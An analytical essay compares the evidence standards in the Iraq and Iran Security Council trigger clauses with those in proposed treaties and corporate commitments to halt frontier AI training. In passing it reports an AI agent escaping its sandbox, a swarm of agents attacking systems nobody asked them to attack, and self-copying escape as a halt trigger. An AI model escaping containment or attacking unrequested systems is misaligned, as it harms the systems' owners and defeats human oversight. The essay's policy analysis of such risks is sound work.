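The loose wording did secure a unanimous vote and bring the inspectors back, and they carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites before they had to leave. A clearer text would probably have failed, because the United States would not have accepted a requirement to get a second vote, and France and Russia would not have authorized an invasion in November.

Byers suggests that the ambiguity also helped the opponents of war protect the general rules against it. Bush had claimed a broad right to attack states that might become dangerous. If he had invaded Iraq on that basis alone, and other states had gone along with it, those rules could have changed or weakened. France and Russia left him a plausible argument from the Council's own resolutions, which confined the damage to one case. Byers calls intentional ambiguity a "legal safety valve" that gains time. The theory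 fits the French ambassador's advice, although the French government also had the simpler motive of avoiding a public quarrel.

After the invasion, American-led teams found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Byers notes that this weakened the claim that Britain and the United States had properly relied on any authority they might have had. The other Council members also became more careful, and they worded the next major resolution on Iraq, in May 2003, very tightly so that nobody could treat it as retroactive approval of the war. Governments that have seen a rival exploit a vague clause will check later texts more closely for vague wording.

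### How snapback works

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran took nearly the opposite approach. Iran accepted wider inspections and limits on its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions. The other participants were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. The UN Security Council unanimously endorsed the deal in a text of 104 pages (United Nations, *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement*, 2015).

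Western governments worried that once the UN lifted its sanctions it could never restore them, because Russia or China would veto the attempt. The deal therefore included a snapback, which turned the vote around. It begins with a dispute procedure of about 35 days:

1. A participant takes its complaint to a joint commission of all the participants, which has 15 days to resolve it.
2. Foreign ministers can then take up to 15 days more. A three-member advisory board can give an opinion in the same period, but the opinion binds nobody.
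3. The commission has five days to consider any such opinion.
4. If the complaining state is still unsatisfied and "deems" the issue to be "significant non-performance", it can notify the Security Council.

Under paragraph 11 of Resolution 2231, the notification must concern an issue that the participant "believes constitutes significant non-performance". The Council then has 30 days to vote on a resolution to *continue* the relief. If no member proposes such a resolution within ten days, the Council's president must do so. If it does not pass, the old sanctions return at midnight Greenwich time after the thirtieth day.

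The drafters did not define "significant", so the condition is as vague as "material breach", but the vagueness caused much less trouble because they had settled whose opinion counted. A government that notifies the Council only has to believe what it writes, presumably in good faith, and nobody is responsible for checking that it does. It does not have to persuade an inspector, a judge or another member. To keep the sanctions relief in place, Iran's supporters would need nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from any permanent member, including the one that complained.

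The power was temporary and risky to use, which may help explain why Russia, China and Iran accepted it. United Nations summaries of the Council's work in 2015 describe both the "snap-back" system and a ten-year limit on the resolution, after which the Iranian nuclear file would leave the agenda. The resolution was due to end on 18 October 2025. Iran also stated in the deal that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop honouring its commitments, so a government that complained frivolously risked freeing Iran from the nuclear limits.

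### The American attempt of 2020

In May 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would stop participating in the deal. His administration later wanted to extend a UN arms embargo on Iran, but when the Security Council voted on 14 August 2020, only the Dominican Republic sided with the United States. Six days later the United States notified the Council of significant non-performance by Iran.

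The evidence for the notification was hard to dispute. Iran had openly exceeded the deal's limits since 2019, which it called a response to American sanctions. The dispute was over whether a state that had left the deal could still use the procedure. American lawyers argued that it could, because paragraph 10 of Resolution 2231 names the United States among the "JCPOA participants" (JCPOA is the abbreviation of the deal's formal title) and the Council had never amended the list. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members, including Britain and France, answered that a government could not leave a deal and keep its privileges.

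Indonesia, which held the Council's presidency that month, declined to take the matter further, so the Council did not vote on continuing the relief. On 19 September the United States declared that the sanctions were back, but hardly anyone else acted as if they were. In December the deal's remaining parties still called Resolution 2231 "fully in force", according to a facilitator's report to the UN Security Council. The Biden administration withdrew the American claim in February 2021.

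If the American lawyers were right, the sanctions had returned automatically despite the objections of thirteen members. In practice those objections mattered a great deal, because even a trigger that requires no decision about evidence works only if other governments accept that the state invoking it is entitled to do so.

### The European notification of 2025

Iran went much further over the following years and accumulated more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short technical step from weapons grade. The United States joined Israel's bombing of Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and inspectors lost track of the stockpile. On 28 August, seven weeks before the power expired, Britain, France and Germany notified the Council.

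South Korea, then president of the Security Council, introduced the required draft to continue Iran's sanctions relief on 8 September (Security Council Report, 2025). The Council rejected it on 19 September by nine votes to four, with Russia, China, Pakistan and Algeria voting in favour (Al Jazeera, *UN Security Council rejects resolution to extend Iran sanctions relief*). A week later Russia and China proposed postponing the whole procedure until 18 April 2026 to give diplomacy more time (Jewish Virtual Library, *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231*, 2025), but they lost by the same margin.

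The sanctions came back on the evening of 27 September in New York (midnight GMT). According to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours pressure on Iran, they require states to freeze certain Iranian assets and stop trading in arms and nuclear goods with Iran, and bar Iran from enriching uranium or testing ballistic missiles designed to carry nuclear weapons.

The default rule probably decided the outcome. The attempt to continue relief fell five votes short, so Britain and France did not need their vetoes. If the same members, with the same views, had instead been voting on whether to impose sanctions, the resolution would have had just the nine votes it needed. Russia and China could then have vetoed it, and Iran would have kept its relief.

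### A quarrel about standing and procedure

Iran, supported by Russia and China, called the outcome unlawful. The three argued that the Europeans had lost the right to complain because they had broken the deal themselves, by failing to deliver its economic benefits and by keeping some sanctions past an agreed date. They also argued that the Europeans had not completed the dispute procedure. The Europeans answered that they had started it in January 2020 and that Iran's breaches were obvious. Britain and France now faced an objection similar to the one they had made in 2020, when they rejected the American notification because of who sent it.

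This disagreement leads to two incompatible accounts of the law, which Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) sets out from the European side. If the notification was valid, only the paragraphs of Resolution 2231 that suspended sanctions have lapsed, and all the earlier measures apply again, along with the committee that supervises them and its panel of experts. If it was invalid, the resolution expired in October 2025 and there are no UN sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme to supervise. Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* quotes the Russian delegation telling the Council that it had "concluded its consideration of the Iranian nuclear issue".

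Reuters, in a report that Dawn carried in March 2026, quoted the Russian ambassador complaining of "hysteria" over alleged Iranian plans for a bomb that the IAEA had never corroborated. The complaint deserved an answer as an argument about policy, but it had no bearing on the snapback. To trigger that, the Europeans only had to believe that Iran was breaking the deal in some significant way, not show that it was building a bomb, and Iran scarcely denied that its enrichment was over the limit.

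### Sanctions without a panel

The restored measures depended on bodies that needed their members' consent to work. The old Resolution 1737 sanctions committee decides by consensus. Nichols (2026) explains in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* that the Council also appoints a panel of experts by consensus. The Secretary-General proposed experts for the panel, but the members never approved them.

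The dispute then held up other Council business, because members could not agree on who would chair the Iran committee and this delayed the allocation of chairs for the other committees. By August the deadlock had lasted a record eight months, according to *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026). When the United States held the presidency in March, it tried to act as the committee's chair and deliver the overdue report itself. Russia and China objected to the meeting and lost the procedural vote by eleven to two, with two abstentions. They lost again by the same numbers in June, according to the United Nations record. A procedural majority could put Iran on the agenda but could not make the committee function.

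The panel's mandate was due to expire on 26 September 2026. On 17 September the United States proposed renewing it for a year. Eleven members voted in favour, but Russia and China vetoed the proposal. According to the Associated Press's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026), the United States accused both countries of wanting to suppress evidence of their own dealings with Iran, and Russia replied that the resolution had no legal basis because the snapback was illegal.

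The 2015 drafters reversed the default for the sanctions but not for the panel that would monitor them. The sanctions stay in force unless the Council votes to end them, which Britain, France or the United States can veto. The panel, however, needed the Council's renewal to continue, and Russia or China could veto that. The sanctions committee has no fixed term, as The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* points out, so it still formally exists. Drafters who want a penalty to survive a deadlock would have to give the inspectors, their appointment and their budget the same protection as the sanctions.

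On 1 October Britain told the UN General Assembly that the sanctions were still "binding on every Member State", according to *UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force* (2026). On the same day Massoud (2026) reported in *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* that the US was trying to create a replacement for the panel. One precedent is the team that a group of like-minded governments set up after Russia ended the UN's monitoring of sanctions on North Korea in 2024. Such a team can publish what it finds, but governments that reject the sanctions have no reason to let it in.

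### Legal effect and obedience

The two texts divided the work of a trigger clause in different ways:

| | Resolution 1441 (Iraq) | Resolution 2231 (Iran) |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | "Further material breach" | "Significant non-performance" |
| Who decides | Disputed: the Council or each state | Any participant in the deal |
| Evidence required | Not stated | The complaining state's belief |
| If the Council is deadlocked | Not stated | Sanctions return |
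| Main legal dispute | Whether states could go to war without another vote | Whether the complaining state still had the right to complain |

The Iranian procedure settled far more in law than the process for Iraq did. It fixed the hour at which sanctions returned and limited the serious legal arguments to standing and procedure, which are narrower questions than whether a country is hiding weapons. Iraq had no comparable fixed moment, and lawyers still disagree about whether the Security Council's authority to use force ever revived.

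The records on obedience are closer. In 2003 the United States and Britain acted on their own reading, and the states that disagreed could not stop them. In 2025 and 2026 Russia and China acted on theirs. American officials say that Russia supplied Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026, in violation of one of the restored resolutions, as a VOA editorial reports. On Russia's reading, no such resolution was in force. Iran itself has kept inspectors out of important sites, so the return of sanctions has not restored the information that the deal once provided. (The bombing of those sites, and the wider war that followed in 2026, make it hard to say how Iran would have behaved under sanctions alone.)

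Still, sanctions can have much of their effect even if Russia and China never join, because each government that does adds some pressure. The European Union reinstated its own measures within two days of the snapback, and Turkey froze Iranian assets that week. A halt on AI training would be more fragile, because either the United States or China could undo it alone by deciding that the wrong state had complained or that the complaint had skipped a procedural step.

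## What do current AI texts say about the evidence that would set off a halt?

No government has yet signed a treaty to halt AI training, but researchers have drafted some, and the leading AI companies have published promises about when they would stop, slow down or wait. We can compare these texts by what condition sets off a halt, who decides whether it has been met, how strong the evidence must be, and what happens then. Most of them address the condition, but very few specify how strong the evidence must be.

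### A ban by numbers and a pause by judgment

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, wants the world to stop working toward superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people. The main rule of the draft agreement it published in November 2025 would apply without any evidence of danger. Countries would prohibit every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any further training of an existing model that uses more than 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, by outside estimates, to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023, so the ban would stop all frontier training from its first day.

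Evidence of danger matters only for smaller runs. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would first report it to an international agency and hand over the training code. The agency could then monitor the run and ask for copies of the unfinished model. Under Article IV, if monitoring "indicates worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the agency could pause that run, or a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe.

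This clause has a condition, a fact-finder and a consequence, but the standard of proof depends on how the agency interprets "indicates" and "worrisome". Both words suggest a low standard. The nine inspectors in the invented clause had to decide whether a model could copy itself out of a real data centre, and being 60 percent sure might not have been enough. Under MIRI's wording, they would only have to find three escapes in twenty attempts worrisome, and they probably would. The pause has no end date, so the developer could not wait for it to run out.

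A trigger this loose makes sense for small runs. The loss from halting for nothing, *H* in the earlier formula, is low when the run is far below the frontier, so even a modest probability of danger justifies stopping. If a treaty that permitted frontier training used the same clause, *H* would be very large, and governments would care a great deal about what the agency found worrisome.

MIRI's draft is more exact about intent. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. An agency could not easily prove that a developer was trying to build such a system, so under the draft anyone who breaks the limits without permission is presumed to be aiming for superintelligence. The agency would avoid the difficulty Bosnia faced at the International Court of Justice, where it lost much of its case for lack of proof of intent.

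The text is less clear about who makes the final decision on a violation. If the agency determines that a declared run violates the treaty, it must give every party enough information "to determine whether a violation occurred". Each government could then make its own finding, and Article IV does not settle whose finding counts. The Security Council left much the same question open in Resolution 1441.

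The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, proposed in March 2025, would let frontier training continue under supervision. AI safety institutes, which test advanced models for governments, would audit the largest models, and development would have to pause if the institutes found the risk unacceptable. An institute can call a risk unacceptable without being sure that a disaster will happen, so this wording helps inspectors in the same way that "a serious risk" helped Bosnia.

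But "unacceptable" also leaves each institute to decide how to weigh a missed danger against a needless halt. One institute might want a pause when the danger is 10 percent likely and another only when it is 90 percent likely, and both could fairly say they were applying the treaty's words.

### Companies that promised to stop

Companies made conditional promises to stop before governments made theirs. In an "if-then commitment", a developer promises to take a specific step, such as pausing the training of more powerful models, if its systems reach a certain capability level. Open Philanthropy links the interest in these commitments to disagreements about how fast AI will progress. Someone who expects dangerous AI next year and someone who thinks it will never arrive can both accept a promise about what to do if it appears.

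The promise postpones their disagreement but may not end it. They will still have to agree that the dangerous capability has appeared, and the person who never expected it will probably want more evidence.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies committed to set thresholds at which they would consider severe risks intolerable and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had reached them.

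OpenAI has since come close enough to one of its thresholds to show why the standard of evidence matters. The 2025 edition of its Preparedness Framework requires the company to halt further development at the "Critical" level, the most dangerous rating, until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out critical cyber capabilities in one of its models (Bilge 2026, *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*).

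OpenAI's announcement would be enough to set off a halt if the standard were that testers cannot rule out a dangerous capability, as when the International Atomic Energy Agency is "not able to verify" that no nuclear material is missing. Under a slightly different standard, which required testers to find the capability, the same test results would be only a warning.

Who assesses the evidence may also change. According to a *Financial Times* report cited by Bilge, OpenAI then dismantled the team responsible for assessing whether a model had reached a dangerous threshold. Bilge writes for ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence. A company can reorganize its own assessment team at any time, which a state could not easily do to an international inspectorate.

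OpenAI did stop for a while soon afterwards. It says that in September it suspended training and testing of its strongest models, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent broke out of its sandbox, the closed environment where it was supposed to stay. A company has less room to dispute an escape that has already happened than a capability that testers cannot rule out, although it might still dispute how serious the escape was.

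In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to help it instead. The charter gives a rough standard for when this would apply. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", which is the balance-of-probabilities standard with a two-year time limit.

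This was only an illustration, since OpenAI meant to settle the details case by case, and the probability concerned a rival's success, not a danger. Still, it shows that a drafter can write a usable standard in a few words. OpenAI's newer language is looser. In *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), the chief executive expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other developers to ensure serious safety problems are "sufficiently solved" before it goes further, but he gives no test for "sufficiently".

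### Slowing down without stopping

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, rejects a halt. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Under his proposal, companies would take adequate time to build safeguards and to align their models, or make them reliably do what people intend, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. He hopes slowing down could gain a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability.

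Two pieces of evidence changed Amodei's mind about speed. The first was that AI had begun to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI, which is called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei concedes that the incident is easy to dismiss, because no one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But he worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over computers across the internet.

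Someone who wanted a halt could cite the same incident, which Amodei takes as a reason to slow down and a sceptic would take as one company's mistake. There is little dispute about what the agents did, so the three differ mainly over what the incident predicts and how much certainty a drastic response needs.

The September plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, which Anthropic committed to at once. Second, companies in democracies would coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei does not insist on that order. Because the evaluators would check that companies keep their promises and help assess how they train their models, a future fact-finder would have much better information, but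 would still need to know what counts as "adequate" time.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build it first and that AI has great benefits, and believes it can be built safely. In brackets, Amodei adds a small conditional halt: "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

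Anthropic's promise to stop applies if Anthropic itself comes to believe that safe AI is impossible. The 2015 Iran deal also relied on a party's belief, but any participating government that wanted to restore the sanctions could act on its own belief by complaining, and the process then followed a timetable. Under Anthropic's promise, only the belief of the company that would have to stop counts, and that company has strong commercial reasons to keep believing that safe AI is possible. The promise could still be sincere, but outsiders would find it very hard to tell when Anthropic had broken it.

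The November essay also outlines five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", and pacing the frontier. Since Amodei thinks recursive self-improvement has already begun across the industry, the effect of a speed limit would depend heavily on what "full" means. A limit would also require a way to measure speed, and OpenAI proposed such a measure the same month.

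### Perplexity as a speedometer

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A language model works through a text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one) and gives a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the tokens that really came next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, its loss is

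*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*,

and its perplexity is *e* to the power *L*.

Suppose a model gives one correct token a probability of 1/4 and the next a probability of 1/16. Its loss is about 2.08 and its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a loss of zero.

Researchers measure perplexity after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the scores OpenAI published are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and less than 0.8 for the newest models. These scores must be logarithms, because perplexity can't go below 1. Over the period of this seemingly small drop, the models went from fluent conversation to expert hacking and new results in mathematics.

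Pachocki defends the measure by arguing that most of what modern AI can do comes from one process, training a model to predict (or equivalently to compress) a huge amount of data. Improvements in prediction should therefore track general ability more closely than a test of any single skill would. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, agrees that perplexity has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

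Publishing its scores gives competitors a clearer view of where OpenAI stands, but Pachocki judged shared safety measures urgent enough to justify this. Some staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, welcomed the idea. One of them thought perplexity was much better for pacing than training compute alone, because developers keep learning to get more from the same amount of compute, but wasn't sure it was exactly the right metric.

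Under the proposal, developers would agree on common limits based on "perplexity and other measurements" and promise not to cross those limits until they understood their models better and had better tools to monitor them. They would also agree on common tests and check each other's safety claims.

A developer can tell from perplexity when it has reached a limit, but not when it may go past that limit. Somebody must first decide whether people understand the model and can monitor it well enough, and Pachocki suggests no number for understanding. His proposal resembles the invented halt clause, which has an exact compute limit but no standard of proof.

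### Proving safety instead of danger

A week later, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, built the measure into a broader proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Downes (2026), a short commentary with the same title, quotes its two principles. There should be evolving limits on how far superintelligence surpasses people, and going beyond each capability threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

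The word "demonstrating" in OpenAI's principle puts the burden of proof on the developer, which must wait at the threshold until it shows that its safeguards are good enough. In the invented clause, the state that wants a halt bears that burden.

Putting the burden of proof on the developer also reverses the effect of a strict standard. Suppose the nine inspectors think it 60 percent likely that a developer's safeguards are sufficient. If the standard is the balance of probabilities, the developer has proved its case and training can go ahead. If the standard is clear and convincing evidence, training stays halted. A government that fears the technology would therefore want a high standard here, but a low one if inspectors had to prove danger. A treaty that omits the standard has the same gap whichever side bears the burden.

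OpenAI's proposal has larger gaps. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the company does not say where the first limit should sit, who would check that developers respect it, or what would happen if a developer broke it. Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Putting the burden of proof on developers would be a serious concession if anyone else could judge whether they had met it. Until someone else can, the burden has little effect, because a developer that judges its own safeguards can always be satisfied with them.

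### What a perplexity limit would miss

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing Anthropic's loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan values loss as a research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan argues that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable and would push developers toward more reinforcement learning.

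Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards it for good results. It does not affect pretraining loss. Lorica gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) points out that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later. If developers had agreed in 2023 on a limit just beyond GPT-4's score, they could probably have built GPT-5.2 without crossing it. OpenAI's pretraining has improved quickly again only since GPT-5.3.

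Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* also gives a rough estimate of how much a limit would slow AI progress. Among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, capability scores for models with the same perplexity rose 52 percent as fast as scores at the frontier, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. On this estimate, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

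Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading companies' closed models. The figure comes from a period with no cap on perplexity. Under a cap, developers would move money and staff into reinforcement learning and into giving models more computing time per answer, so the slowdown could be smaller than the figure suggests. Lorica notes that they could also use the wait to find better training methods, then advance quickly once the limit was relaxed. Kaplan thinks reinforcement learning has its own alignment problems, so a limit that encouraged more of it might make models harder to trust.

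The scores are also hard to compare between companies, because developers divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, both of which can change the score. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for a change in its own tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of held-out text. Even if Ord is wrong, a treaty would need rules about whose text to use and how to count tokens, and a state close to the limit would have a strong incentive to dispute them.

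A deeper problem is that nobody knows which score is dangerous. Mowshowitz quotes a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. Negotiators could write a limit of 0.75 into a treaty, and everyone could see whether a model had crossed it, but they would be guessing about which abilities the limit kept out. Crossing the limit might still be a good moment to stop and look, but it would be weak evidence that a particular model was dangerous.

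Neither company disputes the main aim. Kaplan wants to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and Pachocki wants progress to wait for human understanding. They disagree about how to measure this, and both still need a way to decide when oversight or understanding is good enough.

### The White House Accord and a bill in Congress

Six companies have signed a text together, but it contains no halt. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump had that day ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" as their term for AI.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

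1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives their reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Suppose the outside evaluator finds that a company's monitoring has failed and that its newest model may be able to escape. The evaluator reports this to the board committee, which makes sure the company fixes the fault. This arrangement does not require the company to stop training while it does so, though the committee could order a stop at its own discretion.

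The accord creates no legal duties, and Trump called it "morally binding". The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and Altman has suggested that they could discuss perplexity at those meetings. The accord may therefore eventually lead to something more exact, as the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer did, but that would take another agreement.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September, is stricter. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain listed "precursor" traits. The list lets the law apply before anyone has built a superintelligence and gives investigators something narrower to look for than "worrisome" behaviour, though they would still need evidence that a system had one of the traits.

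A missing standard of proof matters less in a national law than in a treaty. American courts have default standards for civil and criminal cases, and the parties cannot refuse the court's jurisdiction. A treaty that borrowed the list of traits would not come with those courts or their default standards.

### Deliberate silence or an unfinished draft?

The accord is probably the best example of constructive ambiguity among these texts. Its drafters wrote that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls the accord "deliberately light-touch" and its reference to later law vague. Amodei, who wants legislation, told reporters the accord was only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. Both men could take the sentence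 about future law as support for their own views.

The absence of a halt also looks deliberate. Trump had resisted calls for new safety rules and said AI companies should police themselves. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them. A mandatory halt would have contradicted the policy that the accord was meant to express.

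Most of the other omissions look more like those of an early draft. MIRI's drafters left notes in square brackets where an annex would have to supply details, including how the agency would monitor training runs. They also let the agency change the compute limits later. No rival government had objected to a clearer word than "worrisome". The drafters may have used it as a placeholder, or they may have wanted the agency to have wide discretion.

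Amodei calls the November principles an "early outline", and OpenAI presents its proposal as a starting point. Altman and Brockman say they leave part of the question open because society, not their company, must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. That is a fair reason for not choosing the final limit, but it doesn't explain why they named no checker, since a company can propose one without deciding anything for society.

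Vagueness can also suit a company that expects to reach the threshold itself. If "sufficient" has no fixed meaning, OpenAI gives up little by endorsing the threshold. But there are innocent explanations. Researchers cannot yet measure how well they understand a model, and OpenAI may not have worked out the details of a proposal it published only at the end of November. We can't determine which explanation is right from the wording alone.

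Constructive ambiguity requires at least two parties who know they disagree, so vague wording in a proposal that a company writes alone does not yet qualify. It could become constructive ambiguity later if negotiators adopted terms such as "sufficient safeguards" or "unacceptable risk" because each side had a different level of proof in mind.

### The texts compared

The table puts the four questions to the main texts. MIRI's draft has two rows because its ban and its pause work differently.

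| Text | Condition | Who decides | Standard of proof | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, main limit | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Agency and parties | No proof of danger needed | Ban |
| MIRI draft, smaller runs | "Worrisome" capabilities or behaviours | International agency | Monitoring "indicates" them | Pause until the agency considers training safe |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Unacceptable risk | AI safety institutes | Left to the institutes' judgment | Pause |
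| Seoul commitments | Risk above a company's own threshold | Each company | Each company's own | No development or deployment, in the extreme |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Safe AI is impossible | Anthropic | Its belief | Anthropic stops |
| White House Accord | Faults in a company's controls | Auditors and a board committee | Not stated | The company fixes them |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Threshold reached without "sufficient safeguards" | Not stated | Developer must demonstrate them, but no passing test | No progress past the threshold |
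| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence or listed precursor traits | US authorities and courts | Courts have default standards | Ban |

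## Would an unstated standard bring the United States and China to sign?

No one has offered the United States and China a treaty to halt AI training, so we can't see whether they would sign one more readily if it left out the standard of proof. But we can see how they have responded to the several vague texts about AI that governments have produced since 2023.

### Five vague texts, four outcomes

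The five texts below came out of international summits or leaders' meetings, and none is legally binding.

| Text | How precise it was | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Vague: shared concern and joint research | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Mostly vague, but named some dangerous capabilities | Signed | Did not sign |
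| Paris statement, February 2025 | Vague: "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI | Did not sign | Signed |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Vague: voluntary measures | Signed | Signed |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Mostly vague, with a few more definite promises by companies | Did not sign | Did not sign |

All five texts in the table were loosely worded, yet every possible outcome occurred, so vagueness can't have decided who signed. It may still have been necessary for the two joint signatures, but we can't tell, because the table contains no precise text to compare them with, and none of the five would have stopped a training run.

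The joint signatures committed the two countries to very little. At Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to cooperate on research. In New Delhi, more than 80 countries endorsed a declaration listing voluntary measures. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the New Delhi summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. His government was still able to endorse the declaration because it didn't govern anything.

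The Seoul statement was slightly more specific. Ministers named some worrying capabilities, such as an AI evading human oversight or copying itself without permission, and planned to work on thresholds for severe risks. China took part in the summit but did not sign. The added detail may have deterred it, though it could have had other reasons.

Negotiators who leave a number for a later meeting depend on that meeting's host wanting to set it. TVC News recounts that governments and companies expected the next summit, in Paris, to set thresholds that would require international action. France promoted investment instead. According to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, companies' safety frameworks were presented in hotels around the city. The final text, available on dig.watch as *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial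 Intelligence for People and the Planet*, only "note[s]" the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits.

China and 57 other countries signed the declaration at the Paris AI summit, as The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) reports. The US vice president, JD Vance, warned the summit that over-regulation could hold the industry back. Britain gave nearly the opposite reason for refusing to sign. ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* quotes Britain as saying that the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance. By that account, Britain refused because the text was too vague, though it may have had other reasons, since its closest ally was refusing the same text at the same time.

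### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is the most recent of the five texts and the closest to a halt. President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting where it was agreed on 9 November 2026. In the full text, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers of frontier models promise to build "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control, including during training".

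This promise requires a company to have a shutdown switch but not to use it. The declaration sets no condition for a shutdown and names no one to establish the facts, so the question of a standard of proof doesn't arise. Developers also promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the signers will explore whether a cooperation mechanism on incidents would help. The closest the declaration comes to a standard of proof is its provision that whistleblowers should be able to raise concerns "on reasonable grounds" without retaliation.

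The Dutch government lists nine governments and nine companies as signers. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counts six governments and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta are on neither list. The US government knew what it was declining, because Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had taken part in the discussions.

Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call, even though it set no shared risk limits and let governments interpret almost everything it required of them. This suggests that vague wording is not enough to win their signatures, though China's absence may be weaker evidence because the hosts may never have seriously sought its signature. Governments also care about whose text they are signing. Less than two months earlier, leaders from more than twenty countries had called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI,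 and Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported that France had not signed.

### What the two governments say about limits

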